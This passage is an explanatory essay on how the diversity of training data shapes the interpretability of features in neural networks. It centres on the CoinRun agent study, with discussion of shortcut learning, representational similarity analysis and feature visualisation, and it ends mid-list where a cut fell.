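# How the diversity of training data shapes the features neural networks learn

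## Features, diverse data and three meanings of "human-like"

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Programmers choose the examples and the procedure, but they do not specify what a dog, a coin or a verb is. The network may develop internal detectors for such things during training, which researchers call features. Which features form depends partly on how varied the examples are.

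In one platform game, an agent runs to the right, jumps over obstacles and collects a coin at the end of each level. A network trained on thousands of different levels has a detector that responds to a coin wherever it appears on the screen. Another network, trained on only five levels, has memorised that a certain grey hill scrolls past just before the coin. The two may score the same on those five levels, but on a sixth level with no grey hill, only the coin detector helps. The coin detector is also easier for a person to recognise, because people already have a word for what it detects. The diversity hypothesis of 2020 generalises from such cases. It is the claim that interpretable features, whose meaning people can state and agree on, tend to form at a given level of abstraction (such as edges, objects or game dynamics) if and only if the training data varies enough at that level.

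The network with the hill has real counterparts. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for moving right. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner and the clouds in the background. Both change as the agent progresses, since the timer advances and the clouds slide backwards as the character runs forwards. An agent that received only the scoreboard as input still reached the target reward of 5,000 in training. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised average scores on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. These gains are modest, but the clouds were still visible to the agents.

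### Layers, units and features

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit, or neuron. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit is a channel, which is a small filter that the network applies at every position to map where the filter's pattern occurs in the image.

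A feature is a property of the input that the network computes internally. In the simplest case, a single unit represents it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, unit 150, responded to aeroplanes. The scene labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but no training label marked an aeroplane.

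Many units are polysemantic, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as responding strongly to several unrelated concepts. Suppose one unit responds to coins and to red walls, and a second unit responds only to red walls. Subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's isolates the response to coins. More generally, the activations of a layer with *d* units form a vector *a* in a *d*-dimensional space. A feature can correspond to a direction *v* in that space, and the dot product *a · v* gives the strength of the feature for a particular input.

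Researchers use the word "feature" in several ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things they call features: single neurons, directions, the nodes of a circuit, and the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few items from a long list). Barez and colleagues define a feature more narrowly, as something that corresponds to a concept people can interpret and that causally affects the network's behaviour. That definition suits their purpose, but it can't be used to test the diversity hypothesis because it makes every feature interpretable by definition. Asking when features are interpretable requires a wider definition that includes features nobody can name.

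### What training selects

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. For each weight, the procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. No step uses examples outside the training set, so the network can learn a feature that lowers the loss whether or not that feature is useful on other examples.

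*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have classified these images by at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared in other places, so it had learned to use position.

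New images with the old arrangement come from the training distribution, the full range from which the training data was drawn. The rearranged images are out-of-distribution. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer on the training distribution but not outside it, so whether a cue is a shortcut depends on where the network will be used. Grass predicts cows fairly well if all the photographs are of pastures, but it fails for cows on a beach. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut.

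When several features predict the label, which ones a network learns depends partly on how easy they are to extract. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built images of objects whose shape, texture and colour they could control. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well, in some layers worse than before training. When the choice was between shape and texture, the network favoured shape. This order matched how easily each property could be read out of the untrained network. In a further experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and a hard one, which needs several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but in some cases the easy feature suppressed it despite being less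 reliable. The claim that networks learn "any feature that lowers the loss" therefore needs qualifying, because a network can favour an easily extracted feature over one that is more accurate even on the training data.

Transfer is how well something a network learned on one data distribution works on another. Unit 150 transfers rather well. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 object categories. Using only a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation, they distinguished the two aeroplane categories from the others with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

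### Four ways for data to be diverse

Researchers who call a dataset diverse can mean quite different things. With photographs of cows as the starting point, the data could grow along any of these axes:

- Number of examples: a million photographs of cows on grass in place of a thousand.
- Variation within the examples: the same number of photographs, but with cows on beaches, roads and snow as well.
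- Number of tasks or labels: the same photographs, with labels for breed, age and posture added to the label for species.
- Breadth of subject matter: cows, plus X-rays, cartoons and street signs.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when a dataset merely grows. If grass predicts cows in a thousand photographs, it will still predict them in a million photographs of the same kind. More varied examples can help much more. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports that raising the number of object colours in the training images from 8 to 216 increased out-of-distribution accuracy at recognising shape by 89 percentage points. Accuracy also improved for material and size, which suggests that the network had stopped tying those properties to particular colours. Training with 216 colours and a quarter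 as many images still produced far better out-of-distribution results than training on the full set with 8 colours.

The number of training tasks matters even when the underlying data stays the same. Tabular models predict one column of a data table from the others, so a single table can supply many tasks. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test that kept the tables fixed and varied only the number of prediction tasks. Increasing that number from 5 to tens of thousands raised performance on other datasets from barely above chance to good. How evenly the examples are spread across tasks also matters. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), models trained on 1,000 different instructions, about the minimum needed to handle new ones, did much worse when a few instructions accounted for most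 of the examples, even though the total numbers of instructions and examples were unchanged.

Breadth is the hardest axis to measure, because one new subject may matter more than another. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) added image domains one after another to the training data of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. Some domains considerably improved performance on unseen combinations of style and object, while others helped little or even did slight harm. Outside controlled experiments, the axes also tend to change together. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) found that additional image datasets helped on every held-out domain, but only modestly for microscopy, manufacturing and text recognition. The paper conjectures that these domains depend on simple, low-level features, which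 benefit more from additional images per class than from additional classes. This may well be right, but the comparison cannot test it, because a new dataset adds both images and classes.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

In one sense, a feature is human-like if people can name it. They usually try to name it by looking at the images that activate it most, or at images an optimiser has constructed to activate it (feature visualisation). Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured nameability in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each of 162 vision networks, they used 50 dimensions to describe how the network relates objects to one another, then picked 1,059 representative dimensions from the total. Raters saw the 64 top images for a dimension and judged whether the images shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. The typical rater agreed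 with the majority 67% of the time, so nameability is a matter of degree.

A network is human-like in a second sense if it groups things as people or brains do. Researchers can test this by asking people which of three pictures doesn't belong, then checking whether the distances between the network's representations of the pictures predict the choice. They can also compare the network with recordings from the visual areas of monkey and human brains.

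The remaining sense of "human-like" is using the same cues as people. A network and a person may both answer "cat", but the network may rely on the fur and the person on the outline. Researchers separate the two cues with cue-conflict images, such as a cat's shape filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, among those that follow either shape or texture. People score 0.96, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). The paper also warns that a network can reach a high shape bias by getting a few images right by shape and giving answers that match neither cue on the rest.

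A network can be human-like in one of these senses but not in another, as the cow classifier that relies on grass shows. People can easily name what its grass detector responds to. If the test photographs all show cows on grass and cars on roads, the network will also group cows with cows and cars with cars, just as people would. Yet it relies on a cue that people hardly need, which a photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal. Conversely, a network might rely on the animal's outline, as people do, but spread that information over so many units that nobody can say what any one of them represents.

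Raters could not interpret 78% of the dimensions that seldom recurred across networks, but Mahner and colleagues found that such dimensions contributed as much to a network's grouping of objects as the widely shared ones. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared networks' scores on 69 measures of similarity to human or primate vision. Across the 80 networks with a full set of scores, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. The two networks at the top of the combined ranking came 71st and 75th on similarity to brain recordings. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that, on silhouettes of objects, how often networks give the same answer as people diverges from how often they give the correct one.

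### Probes, interventions and similarity analysis

A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can read a given property from a layer of a network. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it, and fits a classifier that predicts each label from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. High accuracy on new inputs means that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from a late layer of an untrained network, so a probe result needs an untrained network for comparison.

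Names for units have the same weakness. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that a match between a unit's activity and a human concept does not show what the unit does for the network's output. Researchers can test this by intervening, which means changing some activations, leaving the rest of the network alone and observing the result. Bau and colleagues forced selected units to zero in their scene classifier. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This is good evidence that the network used those units, but it does not show that the network holds the information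 only there. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a direction that steers a behaviour may be one of several representations of it.

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by which pairs of stimuli each treats as alike. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed it as a way to relate brain activity, behaviour and computational models. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set out the steps:

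1. Record each system's pattern of activity for every stimulus.
2. Compute the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns, often as one minus their correlation, and arrange the results in a matrix.
3. Correlate the two matrices.

Suppose a network gives dissimilarities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for the pairs cow–horse, horse–car and cow–car, and a brain region gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. Both rank the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. This method is very convenient because it doesn't require matching individual units to brain cells.

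It is also a reason for care, because the comparison discards how each system arrived at its groupings. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two systems can easily score high while classifying objects in different ways, as the grass network would on a test set of pastures and roads. Low scores can also mislead. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple linear features, because easy features dominate the distances between patterns. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) works out the problem mathematically for deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear step between layers. In these networks, the comparison reliably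 reflects a shared function only if further constraints on the representation allow only one possible matrix.

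## CoinRun agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels

The platform game with a coin at the end of each level is a real game called CoinRun, and the diversity hypothesis came from an attempt to work out what a network had learned from playing it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced one agent's running estimate of success back to detectors for coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then trained other agents on fewer levels, and those trained on the fewest lacked most of the recognisable detectors. This is still the most direct evidence for the hypothesis.

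### The game and the agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game whose levels are procedurally generated. A program builds each level at random from a number called a seed, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like. The agent's character dies if it hits an obstacle. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, which is always at the far right. A level ends after 1,000 time steps if it hasn't already ended.

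CoinRun levels vary much more in layout than in artwork. *Network Randomization* (2019) counts 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles, from which the program picks at random for each level. If every background is equally likely, a set of 100 levels will contain about 32 of the 34. Adding more levels therefore mostly gives an agent new arrangements of the same elements, and this is the kind of diversity that the experiments below test.

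Hilton and colleagues trained their main agent for about 2 billion time steps by reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts its weights to earn more reward. At each step the network receives one 64 by 64 pixel colour image. It has no memory of earlier images, so the game shows the character's horizontal and vertical speed as the shades of two small squares in the top left corner. The network has two outputs, a policy and a value function. The policy assigns a probability to each of nine actions, and the program draws the next action from these probabilities. The value function estimates future reward, discounted by 0.1% for each step of delay. Because the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability of reaching the coin, reduced slightly for the time it will take.

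The network has five convolutional layers followed by three layers without spatial structure. Hilton and colleagues adapted it from a standard design with 12 convolutional layers by their count, and using fewer layers seemed to matter most of all their changes. In the smaller network, the features that identify objects were concentrated in the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. In the larger one, they were spread over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to interpret. The finished agent failed about one level in 200.

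### From the value estimate back to objects

To find out which parts of the third layer mattered, the researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations that produced it. If *A(x)* is the layer's activations for an image *x*, and *F* is the rest of the network, from that layer up to the value, then the value is *V(x) = F(A(x))*. A crude attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of *F*, the rate at which the value changes with that activation. This fails when the value has levelled off. Suppose *F* equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the activation is 3, the gradient is zero, so the method attributes none of the output to the activation, although the activation produced all of it.

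The method of integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations:

attribution(*x*) = *A(x)* ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(α*A(x)*) dα

The symbol ⊙ means that matching entries are multiplied. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the line and 0 over the rest, so it averages one third. Multiplying this average by the activation of 3 gives the correct credit of 1. In general, the credits add up to *V(x) − F(0)*, the difference between the value for this image and the value when every activation in the layer is 0. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten points, at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

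This gives one number for every channel at every position in the image, which is too many to look at. The next steps shrink it to a handful of directions:

1. Compute the attributions for a few thousand images sampled from the agent's play.
2. Arrange them in a matrix with one row for each position in each image and one column for each of the 32 channels.
3. Put the positive and negative parts in separate rows, with the signs of the negative parts removed, so that no entry is below zero.
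4. Approximate this matrix as the product of two thinner ones, also without negative entries. This is non-negative matrix factorisation.

One of the thin matrices contains a few directions in the 32-dimensional space of channels. The other records how strongly each direction figures at each position. Most of the directions turned out to lie close to a single channel, so in practice the factorisation largely picked out the channels that mattered most to the value. To name a direction, the researchers looked at the patches of real game images that activated it most. (Constructing images from scratch to activate the agent's units, which works well on photograph classifiers, produced only clouds of colour.)

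In one example with four directions, the labels were "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". Coins generally raised the value, and buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. The labels slightly simplify what the directions responded to. The coin direction also responded to the speed square in the corner when the character was running right at full speed. Another direction, whose top patches all contained buzzsaws, often responded to platforms when no buzzsaw was visible.

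The agent's mistakes fit the labels fairly well. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background sat next to a wall and activated the coin feature. At another point it fell from 94% to 85% when the grey-blue character crouched against a mottled background and activated the buzzsaw feature. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

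### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Attribution describes how the value was computed, but the labels could still misdescribe what the features do in play. To check, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that the layers after the third could no longer receive the buzzsaw direction, then counted the agent's deaths by cause.

If *v* is the direction, the edit uses the projection matrix

*P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²*

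where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector of activations by *P* removes whatever part of it lies along *v* and leaves the rest alone. With three channels and *v* = (0, 1, 0), for instance, the activations (5, 2, 7) become (5, 0, 7). The researchers built *P* into the weights of the next convolutional layer, which then behaves as if the buzzsaw direction were always silent. Nothing else in the network changes, and there is no retraining.

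Each version of the agent played 10,000 levels. The original died on a buzzsaw in 0.37% of levels, and the edited agent in 12.76%. The edited agent did not fail more often from other causes. A similar edit targeting enemies moving left raised deaths from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Deaths from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, partly because enemies can turn round.

For comparison, the researchers ran the original network with the buzzsaws made invisible in the game. The agent then died on buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels, so the edit had caused only about 39% as many extra deaths as making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit raised this to about half, but going further began to harm the agent's other abilities. The agent therefore had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the labelled direction did not capture.

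This is good evidence that the buzzsaw feature was labelled correctly. But even in the agent they understood best, the researchers had found only part of the mechanism for recognising one object, and the part they missed may have been harder to interpret.

### The diversity hypothesis and its two halves

All these features came from one layer. The first layers seemed to contain mostly memorised colour configurations, just enough to pick out the game's few sprites. The later layers responded to mixtures of objects that the researchers found hard to decipher. Hilton and colleagues noticed that the interpretable layer dealt with the locations of objects, which the level generator randomised. By contrast, the artwork came from a small fixed set, and the game's dynamics followed a few simple, fixed rules.

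They generalised this into the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops interpretable features for one level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data is "diverse enough" there. The evidence for the "if" differs from the evidence for the "only if".

"Only if" means that interpretable features will not develop without diversity. The argument is that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general, and that training does not favour general features when a network can do equally well by memorising. An agent that repeatedly sees the same hundred levels can do well by memorising landmarks like the grey hill.

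The "if" half of the hypothesis is that diverse training data leads to interpretable features. Hilton and colleagues did not think this was strictly true, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. A game could vary the colour of the sky endlessly, for example, and the agent would still not need to represent it. They claimed that the "if" half holds very often in practice, because a lack of diversity is usually what stops networks from generalising.

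The hypothesis is hard to falsify because "diverse enough" has no independent measure. Whether or not readable features appear at some level of abstraction, a defender can explain the result by saying that the data was or wasn't diverse enough at that level. Hilton and colleagues listed this as an open problem, noting that even describing precisely how CoinRun's artwork lacks diversity would require defining a distribution over a wider class of games, with CoinRun as a narrow part of it.

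The third layer may also have been the readable one because of how much of the image it covers. Each layer combines a wider area than the one before. Judging from the filter sizes, a channel in the first layer covers a patch 7 pixels across, one in the third covers 24 pixels, and one in the fifth can cover the whole screen. Something the size of a coin or a buzzsaw fits naturally in the third layer, however the levels are generated. The move from 12 convolutional layers to 5 supports this explanation, since it made the features easier to find without any change to the game. The match between the readable layer and the randomised part of the game is therefore suggestive, but it is a single match in a single network. The researchers next ran a better test, in which they kept the layer fixed and changed the diversity of the levels.

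### Seven training-set sizes

The first experiment applied the same method to an agent trained on a fixed set of 100 levels. The agent's estimated value now rose smoothly over each level, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. The features behind this estimate focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

With 100 training levels, the artwork is nearly enough to identify the level, which gives an agent an easy shortcut. There are 34 backgrounds, so each appears in about three levels, and the kind of ground and the colour of the character narrow it down further. With 100,000 levels, each background appears in about 2,900 of them and gives almost no information about how far away the coin is.

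The researchers then trained two agents on each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They used their method to extract eight features from each of the 14 agents. Two people, who weren't told the number of training levels, independently scored how interpretable the features were. Each agent also played 10,000 levels drawn from the full range that the generator can produce. For each training set size, the table shows the two agents' average result on these unseen levels and the average of their four interpretability scores, one from each rater for each agent.

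| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Mean interpretability score | Lowest and highest of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 3.75% and 52.5% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6.25% and 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 23.75% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 53.75% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96.25% |

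Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so success in training gave no hint of these differences.

Hilton and colleagues describe the scores as the percentage of features that were interpretable, but the raters must have given partial credit. If they had marked each of the eight features as either interpretable or not, every score would be a multiple of 12.5%. The published scores are all multiples of 1.25%, as they would be if each feature were marked out of ten. A score of 20% could therefore mean that a few features were clear or that all of them were slightly clear.

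The overall trend is much larger than the noise. The two raters' scores for the same agent differed by an average of 17 percentage points, while the mean score rose by nearly 70 points from the small training sets to the large ones. The lowest of the twelve scores at 10,000 levels or more (53.75%) is slightly above the highest of the sixteen at 3,000 levels or fewer (52.5%).

Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the agents got noticeably better at unseen levels, but their features became no easier to interpret. The average interpretability rating even fell, though only because one rater gave an agent trained on 100 levels 52.5%. The other rater gave the same agent 8.75%. Without the higher score, the average at 100 levels would be 9%, and the averages would rise gently from the start. With so few ratings, it is safest to treat this part of the curve as flat.

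A flat start followed by a steep rise is compatible with the hypothesis, which is only that the data must be diverse enough. But this pattern makes the hypothesis less useful as a guide, because somebody who had stopped at 1,000 levels would have concluded that diversity made no difference. The agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of unseen levels with features that scored only 35%, so an agent can generalise fairly well before most of its important features become readable, at least by this method.

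### Problems with the scores

Hilton and colleagues reported two flaws in their ratings. The raters were not completely blind, because the interface showed a graph of the value over time, and they could tell from a suspiciously smooth graph that an agent had memorised its levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which tends to preserve any chance variation that made it look clear. The researchers therefore called the results primarily illustrative. Neither flaw seems likely to have produced a 70-point gap on its own, but together they could have made the curve look steeper or tidier than it is.

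The scoring criteria are a bigger worry. Raters judged both whether a feature focused consistently on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. Background objects, for example, were not supposed to matter. A detector for the grey hill just before the coin would therefore lose marks for being a shortcut, even if it was interpretable and everybody recognised the hill. So the scores partly measured whether the agent relied on sensible things, which we would expect agents to do more when they can't memorise their levels. Separate scores for the two criteria would have shown how much of the trend was about recognisability.

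Another problem with the second criterion is that attributions can look strange even in a good agent. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network can add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The result is the same, but in the second case a rater would see the wall lowering the value for no apparent reason. Hilton and colleagues gave this example to explain some odd attribution signs in their best agent.

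It also matters that the raters looked at the value function rather than the policy, because the two can need different features. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, a similar game. Two levels open with equivalent scenes on differently coloured backgrounds, and the right move is the same in both, but an agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. At CoinRun's discount rate, a guaranteed reward at those distances would be worth 0.976 and 0.951 of its full amount. Because the opening scenes differ only in appearance, the value function has to learn which background goes with the shorter level to predict both values correctly. An agent trained on 200 levels did assign a higher value to the shorter one.

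So memorising backgrounds can improve the value function of an agent trained on few levels, even if its policy has no use for them. This may explain some of the low scores in CoinRun, but not all of them, because the agents trained on 100 levels failed 37% of unseen levels, so their policies had not learned very general skills either. The same attribution method works on the policy, and scoring those attributions would help to show how much of the problem is specific to the value function. Similarly, a clear coin feature in the value function, even with a good score, does not show that the policy aims for the coin. Agents trained on ordinary CoinRun mostly run to the end of the level and ignore a coin that has been moved elsewhere.

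Eight features per agent is a small sample. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examined how best to allocate a limited number of human judgements, using ratings of 80 units from DINOv2, a large vision network. Rating more units brought the estimate close to the full result faster than rating a few units more carefully. The CoinRun study covered 112 features in all, but only 16 at each training-set size. They were the features with the most influence on the value, not a random selection. That is sensible for finding out what an agent relies on, but it leaves out less prominent features, such as the spare buzzsaw detectors that survived the edit.

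### Diversity or generalisation?

Hilton and colleagues propose that diverse levels force the network to generalise, and that general features are the ones people can interpret. The experiment can't test these two steps separately, because more training levels always meant better performance on unseen levels. The seven training set sizes therefore fall in the same order whether they are ranked by number of levels or by unseen levels completed, and interpretability has the same rank correlation, 0.86, with both.

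If generalisation is what matters, the agent that did better on unseen levels should have had clearer features than the other agent trained on the same number of levels. This was true at three of the seven training-set sizes, about what chance would give. The test is weak, though, because the paired agents' scores on unseen levels differed by less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually by much less.

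A proper test would require improving generalisation while keeping the number of levels fixed, and Raileanu and Fergus provide a way to do this. They used separate networks for the policy and the value function, so that memorising backgrounds to estimate value would not affect the policy's features. They also penalised the policy network if its features revealed which of two moments in a level came first. With 200 training levels per game, their method outperformed previous ones on unseen levels across Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games that includes a version of CoinRun.

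If agents like these had readable features after training on only 200 levels, that would be evidence against the "only if" half of the hypothesis, at least where diversity means the number of levels. It would suggest that a better training method can also produce general features, as diversity does. If their features remained hard to read despite the better performance, that would count against the idea that general features are readable. Either result would be more informative than repeating the original experiment.

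### Memorised levels as features

So far I have taken it for granted that a low score means there was nothing to understand.

 

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that. It studies tiny networks that compress a list of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into two hidden units and then try to reconstruct the list. For an input *x*, the hidden activations are *h = Wx* and the output is *ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each of the 10,000 numbers is a potential feature. Two units can hold more than two features by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. This works best when the features are rarely active at the same time.

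With a small training set, the directions for the 10,000 features formed no meaningful pattern. The hidden activations of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, because the network had stored the examples themselves. With a large training set, the network represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. With training sets of intermediate size, neither the feature directions nor the hidden activations formed a clear pattern, and the network performed worst on new data.

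An agent trained on 100 levels of CoinRun could be doing something similar. One of its directions might represent "about 60 steps into the level with the purple sky and the two pits". A rater looking at the top patches would see an arbitrary piece of scenery and rate the direction as hard to interpret, even though it has a definite meaning. One could test whether a direction's strongest responses come from the same moment in the same level. If they do, the "only if" half of the hypothesis would need rewording, because features learned without diversity may still be interpretable, but as records of particular training examples rather than as things like coins.

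Chris Olah, who worked on both studies, makes a related suggestion in a comment on the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. Features that memorise are very specific and so rarely active, which makes them ideal for superposition. Networks that overfit may therefore be hard to interpret because their features overlap, even if each feature would make sense on its own. Olah offers this as one of several hypotheses and suspects that the truth is a mixture of them.

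The toy networks show how a flat start and a sudden rise could come about, but they are very different from a game-playing agent, and the comparison may not hold. In a follow-up published with the study, Adam Jermyn found that the networks switched to general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training data, though the switch was less clear-cut in networks with more hidden units. He also found that a network trained on 30,000 examples, one of which was repeated several times, stored that example alongside four general features. Memorised features can therefore survive in a network that has mostly learned general ones. Hilton and colleagues had asked whether this happens in agents trained on diverse levels, and that remains unknown for CoinRun.

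As of late 2026, nobody appears to have directly replicated the level-count experiment, either in CoinRun or in another game. Other researchers have borrowed parts of the approach. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, for example, uses the same five-layer design to study a different question in Heist, a game in which the player collects keys to open doors in a fixed order. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven" after seeing their results. They also released the trained agents and the interfaces that the raters used, so new raters could score the same 112 features, with the value graphs hidden, without anyone training an agent.

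## Visualised and nameable features in image classifiers

Hilton and colleagues named their agent's features from patches of real game images, because images generated by an optimiser had shown nothing recognisable. That failure led them to refine the diversity hypothesis. Other evidence comes from photograph classifiers. Researchers have counted the nameable units in networks trained on different image collections, and have tested how well people can predict what a unit responds to.

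### Constructing an image that activates a unit

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay fixed. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image. If *a(x)* is the activation of a unit for an image *x*, the aim is to find the image that maximises

*a(x) − λR(x)*

where *R(x)* is a penalty for looking unnatural, called a regulariser, and λ sets its strength. The search starts from random noise. At each step, a program calculates for every pixel whether a slight increase would raise or lower this total, then shifts the pixel in the direction that raises it.

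*Feature Visualization* (2017), an illustrated article on the method, describes several choices for *a*. One is a channel's activation at a single position in the image. Another is the channel's activation over all positions, which was used for most of the article's pictures. A third is the score for an output category such as "spoon". Maximising this raw score gives better pictures than maximising the category's probability, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is to make the other categories less likely.

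With no regulariser, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing. The network's design is partly responsible, since layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. There are three main families of remedy:

- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They also discourage genuine sharp edges.
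- Random transformations shift the image by a few pixels before each step (jitter), or rotate or rescale it slightly. A pattern that needs every pixel in exactly the right place stops working after a shift, so the search favours patterns that survive one.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second network can generate. These pictures look the most realistic, but it is hard to know which parts of them come from the classifier and which from the generator.

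The search can also adjust the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. This changes which of the many local peaks it is likely to reach, but not which images score highest.

The article applied these techniques to GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The pictures progress from edges and textures in early layers to object parts and whole objects in later ones. One unit in a middle layer responds to several kinds of curve, and one in a later layer responds to various balls.

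A single optimised picture can suggest the wrong name for a unit. For one middle-layer unit in the article, the optimiser produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. It then produced several pictures at once, with an added penalty for resembling one another, measured by which channels were active together in each picture. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. Real photographs confirmed this, as one that activated the unit showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, so no single name fits it.

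Feature names are more useful when researchers can show how the features combine. A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they produce a later feature or an output. The scene classifier's "ski resort" output is a rough example. It depended on units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing the 20 most important units reduced its accuracy nearly to chance. When Bau and colleagues instead switched off the other 492 units in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts fell only from 81.4% to 77.7%, although accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell to 2.1%. Those 20 units are therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. Across scenes, keeping only the 20 most important units for each one lowered its accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. A full account of the circuit would also trace the weights between the units and the output,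 which this experiment did not do.

### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

Hilton and colleagues applied feature visualisation to both GoogLeNet and their CoinRun agent. The networks' first layers, which compute simple sums over neighbouring pixels, produced similar images. The agent's third layer, which contained the coin and buzzsaw detectors, produced only featureless clouds of colour.

They tried to fix this by changing the method and then by changing the game:

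- They increased and decreased the jitter. Rotation and rescaling made less sense, because the game's screen never rotates or changes scale.
- They penalised extreme colours, such as pure red or pure black. The extreme patches shrank, but nothing recognisable replaced them.
- They tried other objectives, such as matching the activations that a real game image produces, or maximising the directions found by matrix factorisation instead of single channels.
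- They retrained the agent on a version of the game whose characters and objects had randomly generated artwork.
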